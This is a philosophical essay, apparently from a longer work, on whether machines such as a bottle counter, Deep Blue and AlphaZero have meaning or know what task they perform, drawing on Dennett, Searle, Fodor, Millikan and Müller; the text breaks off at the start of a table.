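Suppose the plant adds a packing machine that closes a crate whenever the register has gone up by 24. The sensor responds to beam breaks, but the machine fills crates correctly only if 24 counts correspond to 24 bottles. If a sleeve crosses the beam, a crate leaves one bottle short. In the packing machine's use, the number is therefore about bottles.

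Whether the counter's number can represent running time depends on the theory of representation. *Seeing Past Causes*, a thesis on teleological theories, compares two versions for perceptual states. On the first, a state represents F if it has the function of being caused by F. On the second, it represents F if it has the function of varying along with F. Applied to the counter, the first version would prevent the number from representing running time, even if a manager installed the device for that purpose, because the passage of time does not cause the pulses. The second version would allow it. *Seeing Past Causes* defends the second version and accepts that it may give one state several contents, because these serve different explanatory aims. That seems right for the counter. A mechanic looking for a loose wire can reasonably treat the number as a record of pulses, while the packing department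 treats it as a record of bottles.

### The frog that snaps at pellets

Nobody designed the frog's eye, so it is a better test than the counter of whether functions can fix content without anyone's intentions. A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its field of view. In a pond these are usually flies, but the frog will also swallow a lead pellet tossed in front of it. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, a 1959 paper by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, describes the signals involved, and philosophers have argued about the case ever since.

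If the signal from the eye means "fly" or "food", the pellet causes a misrepresentation. If it means "small dark moving thing", the signal is true and the error occurs later, when the frog treats the pellet as food. The choice resembles the one between saying that the counter counts bottles and saying that it counts beam breaks, except that the frog has no installers who could be asked what the signal is for.

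Selection does not obviously settle what the signal represents. The frog's ancestors survived because the signal led them to food, but it did so by responding to small dark moving things. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes this general difficulty as the indeterminacy problem, which a theory faces if it warrants several contents where science and common sense warrant only one. In the paper's example, the activity of certain neurons might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. People disagree about which, but they generally assume that a mental state does not have many such contents at once.

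One reply to the indeterminacy problem uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a thing and selection *for* a property. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise. Natural selection preserved organs that thump, but it selected them for pumping. Perhaps, in the same way, it preserved mechanisms that respond to dark dots but selected them for finding food. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes this as the most common reply and notes that Goode and Griffiths attacked it in a well-known paper.

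There is good reason to doubt that the distinction helps here. The heart's thumping did nothing to keep animals alive, but the fly's pellet-like appearance triggered the frog's tongue and its nutritional value kept the frog alive, so both help explain why frogs have this mechanism. Millikan can answer that the frog's digestion needed food, not dots, just as the packing machine needs bottles. This gives a definite answer if what a signal represents depends on the needs of whatever uses it, but someone who thinks a signal can represent only what the eye can detect will reject that assumption.

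The philosopher Frances Egan, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, concludes that no current theory based on information or function picks out the fine-grained content that people assume mental representations have. It may be unreasonable to expect such content in a frog, which might have no state that distinguishes flies from food. The remaining uncertainty is much smaller than the uncertainty Searle and Putnam tried to create for the wall. The frog's history supports interpreting its signal as "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", but not as "lead pellet", let alone as a move in chess.

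### Moving the counter to a museum

Suppose the plant sells its counter to a museum, which installs it unchanged beside the entrance. Visitors now break the beam. Two people who walk in arm in arm produce one pulse, which is a miscount for the same reason as when two touching bottles produced one. A bottle that rolled through the doorway would now add one to the count by mistake.

Suppose too that nobody resets the register, so it still reads 44 when it arrives. The first visitor turns it to 45. The staff would say that the total is 44 too high, because they want to know how many people have come in. They would probably also say that the last step correctly recorded a visitor, although every earlier step had recorded a bottle.

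*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) discusses a coin detector whose task changes in the same way. The detector is part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters, and Dennett calls it a "two-bitser" ("two bits" is American slang for a quarter). A quarter puts the detector into a state he labels Q. Some slugs, which are worthless metal discs, do so just as reliably, by the same laws of physics. Only the shared purposes of the people who design, own and use the machine make it a detector of quarters that sometimes errs, rather than a flawless detector of quarters and slugs.

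The owner then ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters. The two coins had the same weight, size and metal, so standard drinks machines could not distinguish them. In Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, which is the reverse of how it was in the United States.

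Dennett asks exactly when state Q changes its meaning. Following Millikan, he thinks the answer depends on selection. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it would detect balboas, then the first balboa it accepts is a correct identification. If the machine went to Panama by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean "balboa" once someone recognises that the machine is useful and puts it to work. Dennett also gives the machine a counter, which reads 1,435,792 after ten years of service and which nobody resets for the journey. He thinks the old count doesn't affect what the first acceptance in Panama means, provided someone chose the machine for its new job. By this reasoning, the museum's register correctly records its first visitor.

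Few philosophers would object to any of this as long as it concerns machines. When Dennett first raised the case with Fodor, Fodor called it irrelevant because he agreed with Searle that artifacts have only derived intentionality.

### Dennett's case against original intentionality

Dennett applies the same rules to people. Suppose Jones has seen horses all his life, and someone takes him to a distant planet that has no horses, only "schmorses", which look the same to everyone but a trained biologist. When he sees one, he has the thought he would normally express as "There's a horse". Anyone who believes in original intentionality will think that Jones must have either a false belief about a horse or a true belief about a schmorse (or be too disoriented to have either), even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks this question has no deeper answer than the question about the first coin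 in Panama.

In another case, which Dennett adapts from Putnam, a tribe uses the word "glug" for the invisible explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have encountered is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means gas of this general chemical kind. They know no chemistry, so nothing in their past behaviour favours either meaning, and Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which they meant.

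He also imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than four hundred years, so the sleeper first builds a large robot to carry it. This robot has to find fuel, avoid danger and sometimes form alliances with other robots. Since its owner is unconscious, it must make its own plans, and some of them may go against the owner's interests. It can also report on its internal states and comment on what they mean. According to Fodor and Searle, its states would still have only the meaning its owner's purposes give them, because it is an artifact.

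Dennett then recalls the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. He argues that if the robot's intentionality is derived because the robot exists to preserve something else, then human intentionality is derived for the same reason, from natural selection. On this view, a shopping list in someone's memory is no different in principle from one on paper, because what the items mean depends in both cases on their role in some larger set of purposes. If anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection, even though it does not represent the reasons for its designs.

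He concludes that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean, since their history and circumstances help to determine it. He also concludes that meanings are only as definite as functions. When two accounts of what something is for are equally well supported, no further fact decides between them, and the same is true of accounts of what it means.

### Replies to Dennett

A defender of original intentionality can object to the word "derived". A road sign gets its meaning from people's thoughts, but natural selection has no thoughts from which meaning could derive. If it still produces creatures whose states are about things, their intentionality does not derive from any other intentionality, which is all the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires for intentionality to be original. Many teleological theorists see explaining original intentionality as their main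 aim.

This is a good reply to the robot argument. The sleeper had intentions when building the robot, whereas genes had none when organisms evolved, as Dennett acknowledges. But the reply may not support a permanent difference between people and machines. If a process without a mind can produce original meaning in animals, there is no obvious reason a similar process could not produce it in artifacts.

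Dretske thought that an animal could acquire a state with a definite function by repeatedly encountering things and learning from them, and that the state's meaning would then be the animal's own. In correspondence with Dennett, he accepted that an artifact might acquire original intentionality in this way, although it could not have it when it was first made. The coin detector and the production-line counter learn nothing, so Dretske could agree about both without accepting the conclusion about people.

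Fodor objected that this requires a sharp boundary between a learning period, when a state's meaning is still forming, and a later period, when mistakes become possible. Dennett added that if learning can give states a function within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to give innate states a function over many generations. Dretske replied that there are no innate concepts or beliefs.

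A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, although it surely has no idea why. Dennett thought that this behaviour has a meaning for the cuckoo whether or not the cuckoo can reflect on it, and that the bird differs only in degree from a person who knows exactly what they are doing. Dretske thought that they differ in kind, because the meaning of the internal state helps to explain the behaviour only in the person.

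Another reply is that people know their own thoughts directly. Saul Kripke, discussing plus and quus, voices the idea that a person knows directly, and with a fair degree of certainty, that they mean plus. Millikan calls the underlying assumption meaning rationalism and rejects it. Searle's certainty that he understands English but not Chinese seems to be knowledge of this type. But such knowledge does not settle the cases Dennett relies on, because Jones would be equally certain of what he was thinking whether his thought was about horses or schmorses.

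Tyler Burge defends the reality of content differently. He agrees that what people think depends partly on their surroundings, so Jones's body and brain alone would not fix what his thought is about. But he sees no reason to treat beliefs as useful fictions, because psychological theories that treat them as real are successful. Dennett answers that if content depends on surroundings and functions, any indeterminacy in the functions makes the content indeterminate too. His examples make it plausible that some thoughts have indeterminate content in borderline cases, but they are weaker evidence that no thought has a definite content of its own, since an uncertain verdict about acetylene is compatible with a clear one about water.

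### Müller's paradox of intentions

If the plant's intentions make the counter's number about bottles, one might expect better machines to form intentions of their own and so acquire meaning for themselves. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that a purely computational system could not do this, because it would already need intentions in order to begin. His target is computationalism, the view that the mind is a digital computer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

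1. If the mind is a digital computer, it computes over symbols that are either meaningful or meaningless to it.
2. If they are meaningful, the system must have had meaningful symbols before it could compute with them, so at least some meaning must be innate.
3. If they are meaningless, the system has to acquire meaning without the help of any desires, beliefs or attention, because these already involve meaning.
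4. A system cannot acquire meaning without such states.
5. So computationalism implies innate meaning in either case.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Müller supports with the word "gold". Any use of the word has causal links to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and pieces of fake gold that nobody has detected. None of these links stands out as the one that fixes the meaning. Following Putnam's later work, he concludes that an intention has to select one, so people refer to gold partly because they want to refer to that metal with that word.

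The counter has the same problem. Its number has causal links to the bottles, the lamp, the power supply and the customer whose order started the line. The manager takes the number to be about the bottles because the manager wants to know about bottles, but this doesn't give the counter a desire to refer to anything. Müller compares a computer to a vending machine, in which a causal process leads from the coins to the can without the machine needing to understand any rule.

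Müller thinks that the Chinese room makes the computer's situation look better than it is. The man in the room understands his English instructions, knows that Chinese is a language, and may want to learn it. A purely syntactic system has none of these advantages. Searle tried to show that the man *could* not learn Chinese by manipulating the symbols, but Müller claims only that the system *will* not acquire meaning, because it has no desire to. He suggests that computation alone does not provide desire.

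The intentions in this paradox are those of speakers, or those that the system itself would need, not those of its designers. Designers are more prominent in a later paper, Müller's *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2015). He argues that meaning requires a difference between right and wrong uses of a symbol, and that this difference requires goals. He applies this to robots that learn to communicate, and says that their success is "externally introduced" because programmers chose the settings that produce it. The counter is a clearer example because it has no standards of its own, and registering a sleeve is a mistake only by the plant's standards.

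Teleological theorists would reject the fourth step of the paradox. They think selection can pick out one cause from many without anyone intending it, as it may have done for the frog. Müller draws his evidence from words in a public language, whose speakers do have intentions, and it is not clear that the same condition applies to a signal in an animal's eye. The conclusion is also less damaging if evolution could supply the innate meaning. In his 2015 paper, Müller treats how a species could develop meaning as a solvable scientific problem. But he also points out that having goals is not enough, since plants and single-celled organisms have goals without having meaningful symbols.

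### Does the counter know that it is counting?

The counter's number goes up because real bottles pass, so it has a causal connection with objects, which Harnad found missing from a pure symbol system. If that connection were enough for knowledge, the counter would know about bottles, but few people would say it even knows that it is counting.

There is a fact about which task the counter performs. In the plant, it counts bottles. As with the fire alarm, the task depends on what people installed the device to do, and the museum gives the counter a new task without changing any part of it.

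The counter's register represents a number of bottles, at least in the derived sense, but nothing inside the counter represents the task of counting them. The rule "add one for each pulse" exists only in the wiring, and no cell stores whether the total refers to bottles or visitors. Dennett, in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, credits Turing with a similar insight, that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is.

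The number seems to mean nothing to the counter. On its own, the counter doesn't use the total and would go on in the same way if someone changed the 44 to a 7. The packing machine does respond to the number, so the two machines together use it, and on Millikan's approach such use is a large part of what content requires. But they cannot detect a wrong count, and their use of the number serves the plant rather than the machines.

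The counter's purpose also belongs to the plant. If the counter registers sleeves all day, it is no worse off, but the plant has to deal with customers whose crates were short. A frog that swallows nothing but pellets, by contrast, will starve.

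## A chess program whose moves control something else

The bottling plant's counter got a new task when it moved to the museum, although none of its parts had changed. That may only show how simple a counter is. It adds one for each pulse, so it could count almost anything, whereas a chess program contains rules about knights and pawns that seem to suit a single activity.

Mark Bishop argued in 2002 that a chess program can easily change tasks. In Bishop and Nasuto's retelling, a program controls the pieces in a game against a human opponent, and the same program then controls a strip of coloured lamps in an interactive art installation. Each square of the board corresponds to a lamp, and the value of the piece on the square determines the lamp's colour. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that the purpose of the computation depends entirely on its social use, and that apart from human practices there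 is no fact about what the program is doing.

*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (Bishop, 2020) discusses a simpler machine, once described by Turing, whose single arm clicks round between three positions. An engineer could connect one position to a light, or to the pen of the Writer, an eighteenth-century clockwork figure that still writes short phrases. The arm moves the same way whichever it controls.

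The lamp strip differs from the arm because the rules of chess show up in the lamps. Suppose there are 64 lamps, numbered row by row from White's left-hand corner of the board. When White's king's pawn advances two squares, lamp 13 goes dark and lamp 29 takes on its colour. The knight's colour can now move from lamp 7 to lamp 13, 22 or 24, but not to lamp 23. Anyone who wanted to explain why it can't move to lamp 23 would need the rule for the knight's move, and a chess player who knew the numbering could use the strip to play against the program, though a visitor may see only a pretty pattern.

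So human practices determine whether the strip serves as an artwork or a chessboard, but not which rules govern the changes of colour. It could also serve as both. *Thinking Machine* (2003), an installation at the ICA in London, was a chess program that drew thousands of possible continuations on a screen while visitors played against it. *Thinking Machine 6*, which describes a later version, reports that the creators left out the usual library of openings because they wanted the program to work through every position. The program was presumably still playing chess even though it was in a gallery.

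### Chess and the Six Day War

Jerry Fodor had used a similar example in his 1978 article "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother". According to Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, Fodor's target was artificial intelligence in general and procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semantics is the theory that the meaning of an expression lies in the procedures a machine carries out when it processes it.

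Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, quotes an example that Fodor took from a suggestion by the philosopher Georges Rey. One computer simulates a game of chess and another simulates the Six Day War of 1967. The two machines could happen to go through exactly the same internal steps, so those steps cannot be what makes one program about chess and the other about a war.

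Fodor's argument needs only the possibility of such a pair, and he does not give an example. Rapaport lists some real cases that come close. A method for analysing X-ray diffraction data can also solve Sudoku puzzles, but only after a few modifications. A computer version of the murder-mystery game Clue could work entirely by a general rule of logical inference, and could then also prove theorems unrelated to the game.

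A new interpretation can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. In an example Rapaport takes from Michael Rescorla, two computers run the same program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given the numerals 115 and 20, the program prints 5, which is correct in base 10. If the users of one computer write their numbers in base 13, the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so 5 is the wrong answer for them, even though the computer went through the same steps. Similarly, a war simulation that shared its steps with a chess program would also have to be accurate about the war, which is unlikely to happen by coincidence.

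Rapaport asks whether such a pair of programs contains one algorithm or two, and leaves the question open. He thinks it depends on whether an algorithm has the form "do P" or "in order to accomplish goal G, do P". If the goal is part of the algorithm, playing chess and fighting the war require two algorithms. But a running machine carries out P in the same way whether or not the algorithm states a goal.

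### A number game that is also noughts and crosses

A much smaller game gives an exact example of what Fodor could only imagine. Two players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 9, and neither can choose one already taken. The first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. The psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called this game number scrabble.

Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 sum to 15. They are also the eight lines of this square:

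| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Each row, column and diagonal sums to 15, and no other three numbers do. Taking a number therefore has the same effect as marking its square in noughts and crosses. Here is a complete game between two players, Ann and Ben:

| Turn | Player | Number | Square | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 5 | Centre | |
| 2 | Ben | 7 | Top middle | |
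| 3 | Ann | 6 | Top right | Ann needs 4 to win |
| 4 | Ben | 4 | Bottom left | Ben blocks her |
| 5 | Ann | 8 | Bottom right | Ann needs 1 or 2 to win |
| 6 | Ben | 1 | Middle right | Ben can block only one |
| 7 | Ann | 2 | Top left | 2 + 5 + 8 = 15, a diagonal |

Suppose a program plays this game with a stored list of the eight winning sets. After each turn it checks whether a player holds every member of a set, without doing any addition. It plays the number game when connected to a screen that prints digits, and noughts and crosses when connected to one that draws Os and Xs. Nothing in the program makes one description more correct than the other, so a program written for one game does play the other when connected to the right display.

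Other programs could win the same games by different methods. One might add up each player's numbers and compare the totals with 15. Another might store rows and columns and look for complete lines. The adding program would still play noughts and crosses, but by arithmetic. Someone could read a program's code to find out which method it uses, even if no fact about the code settles which game the program is "really" for.

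The freedom to relabel is also limited. Of the 362,880 ways to match nine numbers with nine squares, only eight turn every winning set into a line, and these are all rotations and reflections of the square above. The number 5 must go in the centre, because it is the only number that belongs to four winning sets, and the even numbers must go in the corners. As with Haugeland's arithmetic machine, most interpretations fail, but here more than one succeeds, and they succeed in every possible game.

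People usually experience these as two different games. Someone who had never seen the square would deny that they were playing noughts and crosses, and would probably play worse than usual. Simon used the game to show how a change of representation can make a problem easier. The games differ for people because they can see at a glance that three marks form a line but have to work out sums. The program with the stored list can do neither, which is a good reason to think that, for it, there are not two games to tell apart.

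### Winograd and Flores on use

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who see computation as a human practice, would say that how people use the program determines which of the two games it is playing. Their book *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) treats computers as tools that express the intentions and commitments of the people who design and use them. Bishop and Nasuto adapt Wittgenstein's remark about words, saying that the meaning of a computation lies in its use.

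Their evidence includes "display hacks", programs that made patterns on early computer screens. On their account, these programs were "drawing a circle" only in an observer's description. The programmers had written operations on symbols that had nothing to do with pictures. When they used the contents of the storage cells as screen coordinates, regular designs appeared that nobody had planned.

A well-known display hack by Marvin Minsky at MIT shows how little such a program needs. It stores two numbers, x and y, and repeats two steps:

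1. Subtract a small fraction of y from x.
2. Add the same fraction of the new x to y.

With a fraction of one tenth and a start at x = 100, y = 0, the next points are (100, 10), (99, 19.9) and (97.01, 29.601). The points go once around the origin in about 63 rounds. They all lie on the ellipse x² + y² − xy/10 = 10,000, which is only about 5 per cent longer than it is wide.

The equation makes it hard to say that the near-circle exists only in the observer's description, since the two steps produce the shape whether or not anyone looks. But the program does not have the *task* of drawing a circle. If the fraction were larger and the figure visibly lopsided, that would be a fault only if somebody wanted a circle.

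The same point applies to the lamps, and Winograd and Flores describe it in terms of breakdowns. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they hold that people normally use a tool without attending to it, and notice its properties when something breaks down. What counts as a breakdown depends on the activity. If the chess program gives away its queen for nothing, it has failed as a practice partner, but for the gallery the lamps have only changed colour again. If a lamp burns out, the gallery has a problem, but a chess player who remembers the position may not.

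How people use a program therefore explains what counts as success and failure better than it explains what the program does. It also provides almost no evidence of knowledge in the machine. A tournament hall, a clock and an opponent would show that people are using the program for chess. Winograd and Flores would not accept any of these, or anything found in the code, as showing that the program knows it is being used for chess.

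### What a rook means

Chess arguably needs less grounding than other subjects do. The blog post *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem* points out that to explain what "rook" means, one only has to say how rooks move and where they start. The same explanation works if the word is replaced with the Chinese character 车, and coins or thumbtacks can serve as rooks. The post concludes that the symbol grounding problem does not apply to concepts defined by their roles in a formal system.

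This is a serious answer to Harnad, at least about chess. His learner with a Chinese/Chinese dictionary looks up one meaningless character after another and never connects any of them to an actual horse. The symbols in a chess rulebook don't need to be connected to anything outside the game. The word "knight" once had something to do with horses, but a player who has never heard of horses can understand everything a knight does in the game. If a chess piece's meaning is just its functional role, then a system that tracks those roles has all of that meaning. The philosopher Holger Lyre would call this functional grounding, rather than causal or social grounding.

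On this view, a lamp on the strip that follows a rook's rules is a rook in the same sense as a thumbtack that follows them, so the program still plays with rooks in the gallery. This explains the changes of colour, which the appeal to use does not. It also implies that a game of chess could take place in a room where nobody has ever heard of chess.

The number game is more difficult. Within the game, 5 and the centre square have the same role, so functional role cannot distinguish them. A defender can accept this and say that taking 5 and taking the centre are the same move under two names. That seems right about the game, but "5" also means a number that people use to count fingers and pay for bread. In the program with the stored list, the token has none of these wider roles, so it would be a mistake to say that it means five. The adding program's token comes a little closer to meaning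 five, because it is also used in sums.

Fodor's war example shows the limit of the argument. The word "tank" in a war simulation refers to vehicles that were in the Sinai in June 1967, and rules for moving tokens don't establish that reference. If the simulation and the chess program had the same internal steps, the functional-role view would imply that the machine fully understood the chess pieces but not the tanks at all, even in a war ministry that had never used it for chess. A defender might say instead that the machine has the structure the two subjects share, and that calling this structure "chess" already assumes one of its uses.

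Even a complete set of roles for the pieces may leave out part of the game. Michael Dummett pointed out in 1959 that someone could learn every legal move, and which final positions count as wins, without learning that players *try* to win. A program that generated random legal moves and labelled the final positions correctly would track the role of every piece, but few people would say it was playing chess the way an opponent does.

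On this view, handling the pieces' roles correctly in new positions would be evidence that a program understands chess. The program should identify what a pinned knight cannot do and when a pawn becomes a queen, and do so equally well when the pieces are renamed. This is a demanding test of whether the program has the structure of chess, but it doesn't test whether the program knows that there is a human activity called chess or that it is taking part in it.

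### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, had to do more than follow the rules because it could not examine every possible game. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Claude Shannon was the first to calculate that perfect play by exhaustive search would require examining 10^120 games, more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

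Chess programs of this type look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate how good each resulting position is with an evaluation function, a formula that turns features of a position into a score. Suppose positive scores favour the program, and it is choosing between a quiet knight move and capturing a pawn. The opponent's two best replies to the knight move lead to scores of +0.3 and +0.1. The replies to the capture lead to +1 and to −8, where the opponent wins the program's queen. The program gives each move the lower of its two scores, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. The knight move therefore gets +0.1 and the capture −8, so the program plays the knight move.

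The program can save time by skipping some replies. Once it has calculated that the knight move guarantees +0.1 and found a reply to the capture that wins the program's queen, it can ignore the other replies, because they cannot make the capture the better choice. The same calculation works over many moves, with the program taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's.

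Deep Blue did this with 480 special chess chips and examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Its evaluation function combined about 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn placement, and its designers worked with grandmasters to adjust how much each counted. It also had a library of openings and tables of solved endings. Because the chips generated moves and scored positions in hardware, many of the rules were built into the wiring, as the thermostat's rule is, while the current position was stored as an explicit record.

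Deep Blue's search produced a pair of squares, one to move from and one to move to. A member of the IBM team read them from a screen and moved the piece. Deep Blue's only contact with the board was through that person.

### Searle's chess room

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of computing, discussed Deep Blue in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Searle reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1999, under the title "I Married a Computer". He understood Kurzweil to be saying that Deep Blue had been thinking, and asked what it could have been thinking about. His answer was "Certainly not about chess", as quoted in the blog post *jon searle i married a computer* (2002).

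Searle supported this with a chess version of the Chinese room, which closely resembles Turing's paper machine behind a closed door. A man who does not know chess wins by following a rulebook for exchanging symbols, unaware that they stand for positions and moves. Searle says that the man understands nothing about chess, and that no computer understands chess just by running the same program.

Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had used Deep Blue to compare how people and current machines approach chess, not as evidence of superior intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec also wrote to the editor, saying in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (1999) that Searle's argument revealed a gulf between the intuitions of traditional philosophy of mind and the newer sciences of mind.

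*jon searle i married a computer* objects more directly that the man would not stay ignorant. His brain would begin to recognise patterns and remember results, and he might become quite good. The post raises the question of when he would really be playing chess. Learning this from Deep Blue's program would take longer than a human lifetime, because at one position a second he would need between about 570 and 1,140 years to do what the machine did in three minutes, but the argument would also work with a simpler rulebook.

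The objection shows that the chess room is a weaker case than the Chinese room. If the rulebook includes a record of 64 places and rules for which tokens may move where, the man can work out the whole game from it. He would not know that other people call it chess or carve the pieces out of wood, but learning this would add very little to his understanding of the game. In the Chinese room, he could not work out which character stands for a hamburger, however long he studied the rules.

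Rapaport had a similar experience with a spreadsheet. Before teaching a course, he followed an assistant's instructions to put a number in each of two cells and a formula in a third, without knowing that he was adding. When she told him, he wondered why she had not said so at the start. He had followed the procedure correctly, and being told what it did was enough for him to recognize it as a task he already knew.

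Searle can reply that these people learn because they already have minds, whereas a computer that runs the rules does not notice what the rules are for. This seems fair. The chess room shows that someone can run a chess program without knowing that it plays chess, but this leaves open whether something in the program represents chess, and one can make the systems reply here too. Searle, though, would not count the quality of play as evidence of knowledge. He would want evidence of something with the causal powers of a brain, which winning games does not provide.

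In 1990 Searle also imagined getting bored in the Chinese room and deciding to interpret the characters as chess moves. He asked which meaning the system would then be giving off. This example is much less convincing than the lamps or the number game, because a conversation in Chinese, read as chess under any fixed code, would almost certainly produce an illegal move within a few characters. Searle could avoid this only by changing the code as he went along, which is the kind of labelling Copeland called dishonest in the case of the wall.

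### The program that brought its queen out early

Dennett used chess computers to introduce the intentional stance in the 1970s. One can predict a machine's behavior from its physics, or from its design, which for a chess program means working through the code. One can also take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine has beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them. This is often the only practical way to predict the moves of a strong chess program. Kasparov, who could not calculate the state of Deep Blue's 480 chips, could still expect it to take an undefended rook.

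In a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett recalled how the designer of one chess program had criticised a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But the rival program contained no statement that the queen should come out early. The tendency emerged from other things that the program did.

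Suppose, for example, that an evaluation function gives points for each square a piece can reach. After both sides advance their king's pawns two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares from its starting position and 13 from the edge of the board on the fifth row. A program that does not look far ahead will favor the queen move because it scores higher, although no line of the code contains a policy about queens. Its search ends too early to show Black developing smaller pieces while attacking the queen.

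Dennett thinks such a program does believe it should get its queen out early, in the only sense in which anything has beliefs. Fodor thought this ignored a distinction. He argued that a machine can follow a rule without storing it, but must store representations of the things the rule applies to. The program represents the queen and the squares. On Fodor's view, its preference for getting the queen out early is a fact about how it processes these representations, and does not have to be one of them.

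The intentional stance works just as well on the lamp strip. A visitor who knows the numbering can predict the colours much better by assuming that the program wants to protect its king than by looking for pleasing patterns. Dennett would therefore have good reason to say that the program is still trying to win at chess, whatever the gallery uses it for. In the number game, assuming that the program wants three numbers that sum to 15 gives the same predictions as assuming that it wants three in a row, and Dennett would say there is no further fact about which one it wants.

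Successful prediction is easier to check than the causal powers Searle asks for, but it may be too easy to achieve, since Dennett is willing to apply the intentional stance even to thermostats. He can reply that a chess program supports far more detailed predictions, and that these fail if we treat it as playing draughts. This is evidence that the program has goals *within* chess, such as saving a rook. Saying that it wants to play chess, or knows that it is playing, would add nothing to the predictions.

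### Deep Blue away from the board

Suppose that during the 1997 match the IBM team had put Kasparov in another room, passed his moves to Deep Blue as usual, and used its replies both to move the pieces and to light the lamps in a gallery. Deep Blue would have made the same moves. If the team had then sent Kasparov home and let visitors choose legal moves by pressing buttons, Deep Blue would not have detected the change, except perhaps as weaker play.

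We can still say that Deep Blue's task was to win chess games. IBM built and tuned it for that, which explains why it had those 8,000 features and not others. The philosophical entry *Computationalism* notes that people often say "the system plays chess" instead of describing the mathematical function from inputs to outputs. That function stays the same in the gallery, so "it plays chess" still describes the structure of what the machine does, while "it entertains visitors" describes what people now want from it. Unlike the production-line counter, the machine keeps much of its old task in the new setting.

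The chess program also represents far more of that task than the counter does. Deep Blue had a record of the position, a way to recognise checkmate, and scores that guided it towards some positions and away from others. If a piece's role in the rules is enough for meaning, some of these states meant something about chess without an interpreter, since the machine used them to choose its moves. But it had no representation of the match, so it could not have recognised that its opponent had gone home, or that a child at the board might prefer an easier game. Language models that play chess can take some of these things into account, which makes them a harder case.

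Deep Blue's evaluations steered it towards winning, so it met Dummett's requirement, which a generator of random legal moves does not. But if a programmer reversed the sign of every score, the same search would look just as thoroughly for ways to lose. The engineers would see their aim of beating Kasparov defeated, while nothing in the machine would register this as a defeat of its own purposes.

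## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and whether a program plays Go

Deep Blue's engineers wrote its evaluation function with advice from grandmasters, so people who understood chess chose nearly everything it represented about the game. DeepMind's programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned from games how to evaluate positions. If Dretske is right that learning can give a state a meaning that did not come from a designer, these programs have a better claim than Deep Blue to know what they are doing.

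In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying the last empty point beside it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Lyre recalls in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) that the result surprised much of the profession, because Go programs had reached only amateur level a few years earlier.

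### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaGo used a policy network to give each possible move a probability and a value network to estimate who would win. AlphaZero does both with one network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) writes this network as a function (p, v) = f(z), where z is the position in numerical form, p is the list of probabilities for the next move, and v is the expected result of the game.

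The program usually does not just play the most probable move. It looks ahead with a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves that the search has already considered until they lead to a new position.
2. Run the network on the new position to get p and v.
3. Use v to update the average value of every move on the way there.

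In the first step of each repetition, the search follows the move with the highest score. The score, with a constant omitted, is Q + P × √N / (1 + n), where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves in that position. After several hundred repetitions, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

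Suppose there are two legal moves and the search has made 16 tries. The network gave the first move a probability of 0.6, and its average value over nine tries is 0.1, so its score is 0.1 + 0.6 × 4/10 = 0.34. The second move has a probability of 0.4 and an average value of 0.3 over seven tries, so its score is 0.3 + 0.4 × 4/8 = 0.5. The search tries the second move next, although the network gave the first a higher probability.

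AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, starting with a network whose settings are random. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to the search's choices and v moves closer to the actual results. If the search in the example makes 800 tries and spends 600 of them on the second move, training pushes that move's probability from 0.4 towards 0.75. The search usually chooses better than the network does alone, so the network improves by imitating it, which in turn improves the next search.

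### What people supply and what the program learns

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a version that came between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, as having learned Go "without human knowledge". This is true of its strategy, but people still supplied a good deal:

| | AlphaGo | AlphaZero |
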